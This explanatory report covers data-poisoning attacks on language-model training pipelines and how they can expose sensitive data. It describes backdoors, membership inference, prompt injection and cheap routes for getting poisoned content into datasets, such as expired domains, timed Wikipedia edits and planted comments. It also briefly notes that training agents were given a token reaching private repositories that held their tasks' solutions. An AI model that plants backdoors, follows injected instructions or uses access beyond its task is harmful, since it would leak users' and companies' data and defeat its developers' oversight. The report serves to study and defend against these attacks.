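# Data poisoning attacks on machine-learning training pipelines and their use for collecting sensitive information

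## How models are trained and where outsiders' data enters

Data poisoning means adding or changing the data used to train a machine-learning model so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker often needs no access to the developer's computers, because developers of language models collect much of their data from sources that anyone can add to. Some attackers want the model to give wrong answers, while others want to obtain information about people in its training data, or from its users or a company that has adapted it.

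A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). The training pipeline is all the work of setting those weights and delivering them to users. Developers often disclose little about their pipelines, even when they give the weights away. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation for 41 model releases against 24 criteria about pretraining, and the average release met 8.9 of them. Developers explained how they had acquired the data for only five of the 27 releases that came with weights but little else.

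Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, satisfied 17 of the 24 points, close to the highest score of 18. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the data at every stage, so a reader can trace it from the web to the finished model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a newer open family of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

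### From the web to a base model

Olmo 3's training data starts with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, so the first outsiders to supply data are the people who wrote those pages. The team took 104 snapshots of the archive, containing 252.6 billion documents. Filters removed pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages not in English. That left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, with the most recently crawled version kept from each group of near-identical pages. A small classifier then scored each page for quality, and the highest-scoring pages went into the training mix up to seven times.

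9.7 billion documents are too many for people to read. Apart from the blocklist, these checks are based on the form of a page, and none of them establishes who wrote it or whether it is true.

Web pages supply 76% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the final mix. Another 14% comes from academic PDFs that the institute crawled itself, and the team did check these for personal data. One language model read the first page of each PDF for login details, government ID numbers, or medical, job and similar details tied to a named person. A smaller model then judged from the first 5,000 characters what kind of document it was. The team decided what to remove by asking whether documents of that type are meant for the public, so a conference paper could list its authors' employers, but a bank statement had to be removed. Ettinger and colleagues report that this removed 4.9% of the PDFs. Because the check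 reads only the opening of a document, it can miss personal data that appears later.

During pretraining, the model predicts each next token in all this text and adjusts its weights after its mistakes. The result is a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical applications. Olmo 3 then goes through a shorter round of training on 100 billion tokens that were chosen more carefully. Some of these come from Reddit threads that another model rewrote as multiple-choice questions, so an outsider's words can enter training in a form the outsider would not recognise.

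In the newer family, other models supply much of the training data. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens behind *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, meaning that a program or another model produced them. For most of this text, the team did not compare mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated code. It reasoned that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that strict checking would discard them and make the data less varied. This argument is sensible for accidental errors, but it does not address errors that someone has planted.

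### Fine-tuning, preference training and recorded task runs

Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller dataset so that it answers requests. For the smaller "thinking" version of Olmo 3, the team gathered about 2.3 million prompts. Of these, about 83,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and 6,800 from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced collection. Other developers' models generated most of the answers. Programs tested some answers, for example by running code, and filtered the rest to remove those with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning or excessive repetition.

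Preference training comes next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard version, in which people compare several answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. An AI judge can replace the people, which is easier to do at scale, but the trained model may inherit the judge's biases. For the thinking models, Ettinger and colleagues used a large model's answer as the preferred one and a much smaller model's answer as the rejected one, without ranking any by hand. They filtered the preferred answers but deliberately left the rejected ones unfiltered, since a bad answer may provide a more useful contrast. In a last round of training, automatic graders scored the model's own attempts. The grader was a mathematics checker, a set of software tests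 or another language model, depending on the task.

Developers now also train many models to be agents, which act through tools such as a browser, email or a database. They do this largely by recording another model as it carries out tasks and training on the recordings. Olmo 3's data includes 6,600 recorded runs in which an agent built on GPT-5 searched Google and opened live web pages, so the owners of those pages also supplied training data.

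*K2-Horizon* uses data from many more outsiders at this stage. Its developers made coding tasks from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared software. They recorded 2.3 million runs of another model attempting these tasks but did not verify the solutions. They also found 1.3 million office files in the same repositories and used many of them to set office tasks. They added another 16.6 million examples from 30 datasets on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data.

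A single program checks every one of these conversations and runs. It rejects any that call nonexistent tools, get stuck in a loop, or contain stray markers from other models' formats. It also catches subtler leftovers. In 9.2% of examples in one snapshot of the synthetic data, the assistant referred to an instruction about wordiness that appeared nowhere in the example, a habit picked up from the models that generated the data. The team wrote most of the program's rules after finding a bad example that had slipped through, so the program is good at catching known kinds of fault.

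### Packaging and use

A finished model is a bundle of files. Besides the final weights, the *K2-Horizon* release contains 380 saved checkpoints and 23 quantised builds, which store the weights at lower precision so that smaller machines can run them. It also includes a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Other people then modify what they download and pass it on. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, report that people commonly share merged weights and adapters (small add-on sets of weights) openly. The original developer does not vouch for these copies, so any checking is left to the person who downloads them.

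Companies often fine-tune models on their own data. *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical fine-tuning dataset at a few hundred to several thousand examples, often from fields such as medicine or law. The base model usually comes from someone else. A hospital that fine-tunes in this way uses its most private records to train a model whose earlier training it may be unable to check.

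The last group is the users, who type questions, upload files and connect their accounts. They can also supply training data, since developers fine-tune later models on collections of user conversations like WildChat.

### Why models memorise some records

Memorisation follows from the way pretraining scores a model. At each token the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that came next. If that token is a digit in somebody's phone number, grammar and general knowledge don't help predict it, so the best guess is *p* = 1/10 and the penalty is about 2.3. The model can lower this penalty only by storing the number in its weights. Each time the number appears again in training, the adjustment moves *p* a little closer to 1.

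Repetition is the best-supported cause of memorisation. *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and finds wide agreement that repeated text is easier to extract, that larger models memorise more and need fewer repeats, and that removing duplicates reduces memorisation. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) gives a small example. The developers of this multilingual model gave it the first half of passages from its training data and compared its continuations with the real second halves. On average, the two shared little wording. One exception was a long medical text in Estonian, which scored 47 out of 100 for shared wording. That text had appeared three times in the Estonian data, twice more in data pairing it with translations, and again in versions in other languages.

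A model can copy a passage even if it appeared only once in the training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) traced passages copied by the model Comma back to its training data, which is open to search. When Comma wrote without any prompt, 1,767 of its outputs contained a copied passage of at least 50 tokens. In 40% of these, the opening of the passage occurred at least a hundred times in the training data, but in 18% it occurred exactly once. Removing duplicates therefore lowers the risk for most records but does not guarantee protection for any particular one. The Olmo 3 recipe also reintroduces some repetition by training the model on the best-scoring pages several times.

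**Membership inference**, one of two kinds of attack that exploit memorisation, uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given record was in its training data. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on notes about patients in an HIV trial, and a neighbour of one patient obtains a routine note that mentions only the patient's weight and blood pressure. The neighbour runs the note through the hospital's model and the original base model. If the hospital's model predicts the note's text far better than the base model does, the note was probably in the training data, and the patient was therefore probably in the HIV trial.

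**Training-data extraction** means getting a model to reproduce records from its training data. The attacker does not need to have the record already. For example, an attacker might type the opening line of a clinic's standard letter with a patient's name in it, and the model might continue with the address and diagnosis from the real letter. Because models also make up plausible addresses, the attacker has to work out which outputs are genuine. Islam and Zaman cite work from 2021 that recovered training examples containing personal information.

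### Prompt injection

A model processes a lot of text that its user did not write, such as web pages, emails and files. This text arrives in the same stream as the user's request, and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in this text, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. For example, a person might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden request to forward the person's latest emails. If the assistant has access to the mailbox, it may forward them.

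An instruction planted in a web page that an agent reads leaves the model's weights unchanged. It doesn't affect users who never open the page, and its effect ends with the run unless the agent has saved the instruction in notes that it will read later. Poisoning changes the weights, so its effects persist wherever the model is used and can reach people who never see the attacker's text. The survey by Li and colleagues makes the same distinction and excludes attacks that work only through prompts or retrieved content.

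A model can learn accidental patterns in its training data. In every one of the recorded coding runs described above, the software sat in a folder with the same name. *K2-Horizon* reports that when the software was somewhere else, the trained model still looked for that folder, and its pass rate fell by 40%. An attacker who poisons training data tries to instill this kind of learned behavior deliberately.

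The same web page can be used for both kinds of attack, because a crawler may collect it for pretraining and an agent may open it while working for a user. Training on live web searches makes the two attacks more alike. During reinforcement learning, the K2 team excludes the text of retrieved pages from the weight updates and trains only on what the model wrote. But a page can still influence what the model does next, and training reinforces those actions if the final answer scores well.

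### Three stores of sensitive information

The first store is the training data that the original developer collected. It includes any personal records that the filters missed and earlier users' conversations with chatbots. Most of these people are strangers to the developer and may not know that their data is included. An attacker can use the model to recover only the parts of these records that its weights have retained.

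The second is a company's private fine-tuning data. The same limit applies, but the dataset is small and the records are more sensitive. Du and colleagues also point out that when the base model is publicly available, an attacker can compare the fine-tuned model with it, a comparison like the neighbour's in the hospital example. Whoever supplied the base model or the training code has also contributed to the process before the private data is added.

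The third store consists of users' conversations with the finished model, their files and the accounts they connect. The model can read this information while it works, so the attack does not depend on memorisation. The attacker needs exfiltration, which means sending data out to someone who is not entitled to it, for instance in an email or in a request to a website the attacker controls. How much an agent could send depends on what it can open, which can be more than anyone intended. The K2 team gave its training agents a GitHub access token so that they could make more requests per hour. *K2-Horizon* reports that the token at first also gave access to the team's private repositories, where the agents could find the solutions to their own tasks.

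## How poisoning attacks are classed

Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker wants, what the attacker can change, when the change happens, and whether the new behaviour needs a trigger (a word, phrase, topic, date or page content that sets it off). These properties are mostly independent. For example, an attacker who can only write web pages might try to ruin a model, insert one false claim into it or extract data from it.

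### The attacker's goal

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make a model too unreliable to use. Security specialists call these availability attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes an early example against spam filters. Researchers added spam containing long runs of words from legitimate emails to the training data, and the filter began to block legitimate emails too. Availability attacks are usually easy to notice because they reduce accuracy on all kinds of input.

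A targeted attack changes a model's answers to a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, the model might give the wrong dose for one medicine and the right dose for every other. The target can also be a group of inputs that share a feature.

A backdoored model misbehaves only when its input contains the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues trace the method to BadNets, a 2017 experiment on image classifiers. BadNets added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch.

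An attacker may also poison a model to collect data. The model might then reveal records from its training set or pass on what its users type. Published classification schemes differ on whether this is a goal of poisoning.

### What the attacker controls

Control over some training data is the easiest kind to get, since anyone who publishes a web page may have it. What an attacker can do with it depends on who sets the labels, which are the answers the model is trained to give. A person who uploads files to a malware-scanning service chooses the files, but antivirus programs decide which ones to label malicious. Such an attacker needs a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example carries the label a careful person would give it. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples. In text pretraining, whoever writes a page also controls its labels, because each label is simply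 the next token in the text.

An attacker who controls a model's weights can alter them directly, without poisoning the training data, and release the model for others to download. In federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model and send their updates to a central server, a single participant can send harmful updates. An attacker who controls the training code can make subtler changes. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that manipulates only the randomness in training and can lower the model's accuracy on classes the attacker picks.

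Some attackers control only the environment that the data comes from, not the dataset itself. They may own a website that a crawler visits or a page that an agent opens during a recorded task.

### The stage and the trigger

NIST divides attacks by stage mainly into those on training and those on deployment. For language models, training includes pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, lists four stages at which attackers can poison data. Two of them come after training: the documents that a deployed system looks up, and the tools and memory of an agent.

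Classing an attack by a single stage can be misleading. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks on agents and distinguishes when an attacker inserts something from when it takes effect, often in a different component. A backdoor inserted during pretraining could lie unused until a company connects the model to its email.

Triggers can take forms other than the patch used in BadNets. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish concrete triggers, such as a fixed word inserted into the text, from "meta-triggers", such as a particular sentence structure. They also include attacks in which the model misbehaves on a class of ordinary, unaltered inputs, such as any question about a certain politician.

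Vassilev and colleagues write that, among attacks on predictive models (those that assign labels or numbers), only backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time. With a language model, users can trigger the backdoor themselves by mentioning a topic, so an attacker who wants their data does not need to take part in the conversation.

### Poisoning as two nested problems

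The standard mathematical statement of data poisoning has two levels, because the attacker is optimising the input to somebody else's optimisation. Let *D* be the honest training data, *P* the examples that the attacker adds, and θ the model's weights. The developer's training run produces

θ̂(*P*) = arg min over θ of Σ ℓ(θ, *z*), for all *z* in *D* ∪ *P*

Here *z* is one training example and *D* ∪ *P* is the two datasets pooled. The loss ℓ is the penalty for a bad prediction, such as the −log *p* penalty in pretraining. Σ adds up the penalties, and "arg min" means the value of θ that makes the total smallest. So θ̂(*P*) is the finished model, in a notation that shows its dependence on the attacker's examples. The attacker's own problem is

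max over *P* in *C* of *A*(θ̂(*P*))

*A* is a score for how well the finished model serves the attacker. *C* is the set of additions that the attacker could feasibly make. For example, an addition might be limited to 200 examples, all of which must pass the developer's filters. If the attacker edits existing examples instead of adding new ones, the edited dataset takes the place of *D* ∪ *P*.

A very small model illustrates both levels. Suppose the model is a single number that estimates an average, the loss is the squared error, and the honest data is 99 records with the value 0. Training then returns the mean of all the records. An attacker who wants the estimate to be 1 can add one record with the value 100, since 100 ÷ 100 = 1. A filter that rejects anything above 10 doesn't prevent the attack, but the attacker then needs 11 records of 10, since 110 ÷ 110 = 1.

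For a neural network, no such formula gives the result of training, so testing each candidate *P* exactly would mean retraining the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who optimise their examples against simpler models, such as linear regression, often with full knowledge of the model and its data. Attackers who know less can build the examples against a substitute model and hope that the effect transfers to the target, or simply flip labels. A failed experiment therefore shows that one method of choosing *P* did not work, but a better choice of *P* might have succeeded.

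The score *A* can express any of the goals, including those that don't require making the model less accurate. If the attacker wants to degrade the model, *A* is the model's average loss on clean test data. If the attacker wants to change one answer, *A* is the probability that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer to that question. If the attacker wants to expose data, *A* can be the share of a set of secret records that the attacker recovers by querying the finished model.

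### A backdoor as two behaviours

A backdoored model behaves in two ways, and two conditions describe them. Let *f* be the finished model, *x* an ordinary input and *y* the proper answer to it. *T* is a function that puts the trigger into an input, and *R* is a function that turns the proper answer into the one the attacker wants. (Fendley and colleagues use the same pair of functions to describe how an attacker makes the poisoned examples.)

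Ordinary behaviour: *f*(*x*) ≈ *y*

Triggered behaviour: *f*(*T*(*x*)) ≈ *R*(*y*)

If *x* is a request to summarise an article and *y* is the summary, *T*(*x*) might be the request with an odd phrase at the end, and *R*(*y*) the summary with an insult in it. The sign ≈ allows for occasional failures and, with free text, for different wordings of the same answer. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the triggered behaviour appears. Someone who tests the model without knowing *T* sees only the ordinary behaviour, so good test scores are poor evidence that a model has no backdoor.

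When the attacker relies on a topic and leaves the input unaltered, *T*(*x*) = *x*, and the two conditions contradict each other if they cover the same inputs. The definition then needs a set *S* of inputs, such as all questions about the politician, with the model giving *R*(*y*) inside *S* and *y* outside it. This also describes a targeted attack on a group of inputs, so targeted attacks and backdoors differ little for language models. Vassilev and colleagues give bad summaries set off by a trigger phrase as an example of targeted poisoning.

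### The published schemes

NIST's scheme first classes attacks by the security property they violate. For predictive models, the properties are availability, integrity (whether the system does what its owner intends) and privacy. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, which means getting around the limits the owner has placed on the system. They then sort the attacks in each category by the capability the attacker needs. Their March 2025 edition was still current in early December 2026.

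Fendley and colleagues review how attackers build poisoning attacks on language models and how well those attacks work. They describe each attack by four specifications: the data points the attacker selects, the trigger function the attacker applies, the behaviour that should result, and how the poison reaches the victim, including whether the attacker hands over data or a finished model. They also sort the literature into concept poisons, stealthy poisons, persistent poisons and poisons for unique tasks. These four areas are better read as research themes than as types, since one attack can be both stealthy and persistent.

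The review's six metrics are more useful for comparing experiments. Besides the attack success rate, they are:

- **clean performance**, or how closely the model matches an unpoisoned one on ordinary inputs
- **efficiency**, which relates the effect to the amount of data the attacker had to poison
- **persistence** through further training, defences or a change of task
- **clean label**, a yes-or-no trait that records whether every poisoned example keeps a correct label
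- **stealthiness**, meaning how well the poisoned data or model escapes detection by a program or a human reviewer.

Earlier authors had used "stealthy" for several of these properties, including low poisoning rates and good performance on clean data, so two papers could both report a stealthy attack but have measured different things.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, ranks risks to applications that use language models. In its current top ten, published in August (OWASP, 2026), "Sensitive Information Disclosure" is second, "Supply Chain" is fourth, and "Data and Model Poisoning" is fifth, down from fourth the year before. OWASP's definition of poisoning, which Vectra AI quotes, covers cases where "an adversary (or unsafe process) manipulates data or model artifacts", so it can include accidents.

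The US research organisation MITRE publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems organised by the steps of an intrusion. Vectra AI counts eight techniques with "poison" in their names in the July 2026 release. They include poisoning training data, publishing poisoned datasets, models or agent tools, and poisoning the documents or context that a deployed system reads. Most are listed under "persistence", the tactic of keeping a foothold, while collecting data is a separate tactic. Analysts can therefore record one incident as poisoning followed by collection, without choosing between them.

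The schemes also use the same words differently. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses "objective" for the part of an example that the attacker changes, such as its label, whereas in NIST's taxonomy the objective is the security property under attack. Fendley and colleagues use "model poisoning" for interfering with the training procedure, and possibly the data, then giving the victim the resulting model. NIST's definition centres on control of the model's parameters but also includes suppliers who add malicious code to a model.

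### Is exposing data a goal of poisoning?

*LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from the previous edition of OWASP's list, calls data poisoning an integrity attack because tampering with training data makes predictions less accurate. Vectra AI also classes it as an integrity attack and contrasts it with data theft. Zhao and colleagues group poisoning attacks by goal into only three types, which are untargeted, targeted and backdoor. NIST's chapter on predictive models connects poisoning with availability and integrity, and treats privacy attacks separately.

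Ordinary privacy attacks, such as membership inference, are classed separately from poisoning because the attacker only queries a finished model. The model leaks information because of how its developer trained it, so removing every poisoned example would not stop the leak.

Privacy attacks can happen without poisoning, but poisoning can also help them, and NIST's own taxonomy contains evidence of this. Its chapter on predictive AI cites two papers on property inference, in which an attacker tries to learn a fact about the whole training set, such as the share of records from one demographic group. Both papers found that poisoning the data first made the inference more effective. The taxonomy's index of attacks on generative models lists backdoor poisoning under both privacy and integrity. Even OWASP's 2025 entry names data exfiltration as a possible result of a backdoor. The entry's reasoning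 about accuracy also fails for a model that answers every question correctly while sending the conversation to someone else.

Exposing data is better classed as a goal, and poisoning as one means to it. Such an attack damages integrity in order to breach privacy. Poisoning contributed to a leak if the attacker learned more from the poisoned model than they could have learned from the same model trained without the poison. In the notation above, its contribution is *A*(θ̂(*P*)) − *A*(θ̂(∅)), where ∅ means that the attacker added nothing. If the difference is zero, the leak is an ordinary privacy failure. The Truth Serum experiments, which used poisoned data to make models reveal other people's records, measured a difference of this kind.

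The scheme of Fendley and colleagues easily covers a model that sends out its user's messages, because a trigger can set off that behaviour. It works less well when poisoning makes a model reveal more about clean records, since the harm falls on data that the attacker never selected or altered.

### Cases at the edge

Poisoning in the strict sense changes what a model has learned, either through its training or by directly altering its weights. Many attacks that people call poisoning leave the weights unchanged. One way to tell the difference is to copy only the weights to a clean computer, add an official chat template and an empty document store, and test whether the model still behaves as the attacker intended.

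**A poisoned document store** fails this check. Many assistants look up relevant documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Vectra AI cites *PoisonedRAG*, which reported a 90% success rate from inserting five malicious texts per target question into a database of millions. The attack is serious, but deleting the texts ends it. Classification schemes name it differently. Vassilev and colleagues treat changes to documents that a model reads at run time as indirect prompt injection, and ATLAS has a separate technique for it. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a summary by the training company HackerDNA, includes poisoned retrieval data under Data and Model Poisoning. "Prompt injection" is also imprecise when the planted document contains a false statement but no instruction.

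**A poisoned assistant memory** also falls outside the strict definition of poisoning. The attacker gets the assistant to save a harmful note, which it rereads in later sessions. The effect can last for months, so persistence alone cannot define poisoning. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP's new edition covers persistence in memory under prompt injection. Truong-Le and colleagues put memory and document stores in one class and backdoors in another. Tampering with a memory or document store becomes strict poisoning if a developer later trains a model on the stored text.

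A tampered chat template is harder to classify. An attacker could make this small program add hidden instructions to the model's input only when a certain phrase appears. The whole package would then meet both conditions for a backdoor, even though the weights are clean and replacing the template removes the problem. This is a backdoor without poisoning, though OWASP's wording about "model artifacts" would still cover it. Someone who checked only the training data would miss it.

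**A model file that carries ordinary malware** can do damage before the model produces any output, because some file formats, including Python's pickle, can run code when a program opens them. The attack would work even if the model's weights were random numbers. OWASP's 2025 text describes this as a risk beyond data poisoning, and according to HackerDNA, the 2026 edition puts it under Supply Chain. Vectra AI, however, calls it "artifact poisoning" and files it under the ATLAS technique for publishing poisoned artifacts. NIST's general rule is that attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning are in scope and attacks on the surrounding platform belong to traditional cybersecurity, though its remark about malicious code from suppliers is less clear.

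**A dataset whose loading script runs code** is malware for the same reason, even though it is distributed as training data. Vectra AI makes this distinction about the malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines in July 2026. Such malware can also deliver a poisoning attack if the script uses its access to rewrite other training records and a developer then trains on them.

### Why the boundary changes the count

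A broad definition of poisoning can make it look common based on evidence about something else. JFrog, a software company, counted 495 malicious models on Hugging Face in 2025, but that count can't be used to estimate how many models have poisoned weights without checking what each file does. Vectra AI searched several large industry surveys for a figure on how often data poisoning happens and found none. The World Economic Forum's 64-page 2026 cybersecurity outlook does not contain the word "poison".

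Data poisoning's fifth place in the OWASP ranking doesn't measure how often it happens, because practitioners' votes made up three-quarters of the ranking, according to Invicti. The remaining quarter came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. These databases are suited to recording software flaws and may never list a quietly altered training set. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident data alone, which OWASP attributes partly to successful defence. For poisoning, a low count might equally mean that attacks went unnoticed.

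Truong-Le and colleagues found 284 distinct attacks in 98 sources, but they counted mechanisms, many of them from experiments, rather than events. They counted two attacks in the same file separately if one relied on the model following instructions and the other on a computer running code. This rule also works well for incidents, because the remedies differ. A company can delete a malicious file or a false document, but if a model's weights are poisoned, it may have to check the data again and retrain the model, or replace it.

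The table places the attack families on the axes, with the strict sense of poisoning in the last column.

| Attack family | Goal | What the attacker controls | Stage of the change | Trigger | Strict poisoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web pages or public datasets | Degrade the model, change answers or plant a backdoor | Data, or the sites it comes from | Pretraining | Only for a backdoor | Yes |
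| Poisoned fine-tuning or preference data | Degrade the model, change answers or plant a backdoor | Data, sometimes labels | Fine-tuning or preference training | Only for a backdoor | Yes |
| Poison that makes a model reveal other people's records | Expose training data | Data | Pretraining or fine-tuning | Not necessarily; the attacker queries the model | Yes |
| Altered base model that captures fine-tuning data | Expose a company's private data | Weights | Before the company's fine-tuning | Depends on the design | Yes, as model poisoning |
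| Tampered training code | Expose a company's private data | Code | Fine-tuning | Depends on the design | Only if it changes what the model learns |
| Poisoning combined with prompt injection | Misdirect the model or expose users' data | Data or weights, plus text the model reads later | Training, then use | Often | Yes, for the training part |
| Backdoored model that collects users' data | Expose users' data | Data or weights | Training, or before release | Yes; users may supply it | Yes |
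| Tampered chat template | Change answers or expose users' data | Template code | Packaging | Optional | No |
| Poisoned document store | Change answers or expose users' data | Documents | Use | A question that retrieves the document | No |
| Poisoned assistant memory | Change answers or expose users' data | Saved notes | Use | A later session that reads the note | No |
| Malware in a model file or dataset script | Take over the computer or steal from it | Code | Loading | None needed | No |

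## How poisoned data gets into training and how little is needed

Most experiments on data poisoning begin with the attacker's examples already in the training set, so they measure the poison's effects but not how hard it is to get it there. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways for an outsider with little money to get chosen content into well-known datasets.

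### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

Some image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, because the image files are too large to distribute or doing so would raise copyright problems. Anyone who wants the data downloads the images from those addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images. The list is fixed, but whoever controls an address can put a different image there. Owners often let domain names expire, so an attacker can buy one instead of breaking into a website.

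In 2023, $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images. When COYO-700M, a similar dataset, came out after nearly a year of collection, domains hosting 0.1% of its images were already on sale for less than $1,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains in ten datasets and logged requests to them, returning an error instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also tested the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. After they replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, the model they trained mislabelled the target image 60% of the time.

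They searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already done this, and found only a domain speculator serving adverts.

The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, which no longer matches if anyone alters the file. After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes of their images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. The check also rejects images that a website has merely resized or saved again. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three large datasets that came out after the paper's first release had no hashes.

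Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so someone who buys a domain later can't change the archived copy. To poison text in the archive, an attacker has to control the page when the crawler visits.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on its live site and publishes regular copies of the whole encyclopedia instead. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a copy permanently keeps whatever was on the page when the copying program reached it. For English Wikipedia, the program started on the 1st and 20th of each month and worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. An attacker could therefore predict the time *t* at which it would reach article *i*:

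*t*(*i*) ≈ start of this copy + (time the program took to reach *i* in the last copy)

These predictions were usually right to within 30 minutes. About 32% of the edits that volunteers undid had stayed up for more than an hour. Carlini and colleagues used these two measurements, without making any edits, to estimate that well-timed edits could have reached the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. The estimate doesn't account for blocked accounts or limits on how fast one person can edit, so an attacker would probably have altered fewer articles.

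The paper suggests copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that volunteers' corrections can be applied to it. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the procedure.

### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the data pool behind Olmo 3. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at comment sections, which are spread over the whole web. They took archived pages, replaced real comments with their own text, and ran the pages through Olmo 3's text extraction and filters. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed all the filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an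 attempt on a random page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. An attacker who first picked out the pages with comment sections would need only roughly 6,300 attempts, because about 4% of planted comments survived. However, the researchers couldn't tell which sites would have blocked an automated poster. They also found that adverts bought through automated networks don't get into the training data, because their content is missing from the plain text that crawlers extract.

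Some opponents of AI run tools that feed crawlers endless generated pages, or text and code with deliberate mistakes. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of three such tools and found 564 distinct documents in the Common Crawl web archive. One page had reached FineWeb, a widely used pretraining dataset built from that archive. They also ran code from one tool through a public filtering pipeline. Two-thirds of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, but 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of real code. For one tool's text, a trivial change in punctuation raised the pass rate from 16.4% to 91.9%. These results show that deliberately bad data from outsiders can get through filtering, but not that any model learned something harmful from it.

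### Uploaded datasets and contributed conversations

Fine-tuning data has fewer sources, but some are open to outsiders. Anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, and the *K2-Horizon* developers took examples from 30 datasets there. If a developer adopts an attacker's dataset, the attacker doesn't have to wait for a crawler and can write both the questions and the answers.

The people whose conversations went into Olmo 3 had less control, because they chose the prompts but other models wrote most of the answers. Paid workers who rank answers for preference training have more influence. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) suggests that attackers could pose as such workers on crowdsourcing sites and deliberately give wrong labels. Attackers can also use crowdsourced fine-tuning data to make a model leak other contributors'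 records. Researchers have studied web crawling much more than how easily outsiders could get into this stage.

### How many documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text an attack needs. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the standard amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

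The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each one contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could test for it in a base model without fine-tuning. They measured it with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average −log *p* penalty. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a blind pick from 50 options. They added the trigger to 300 test passages, and a rise in perplexity of more than 50 meant that the text was visibly broken.

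The rise exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed in all of them with 100. The backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in each model, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of 260 billion tokens, or about 416,000 tokens. That is about 1,660 per document, close to the paper's own average of 1,680, which gives a total of 420,000. The table compares this with an attacker who needs a fixed 0.1% of the data, as some earlier experiments had assumed, and uses documents of the same length.

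| Model size | Clean text, in tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
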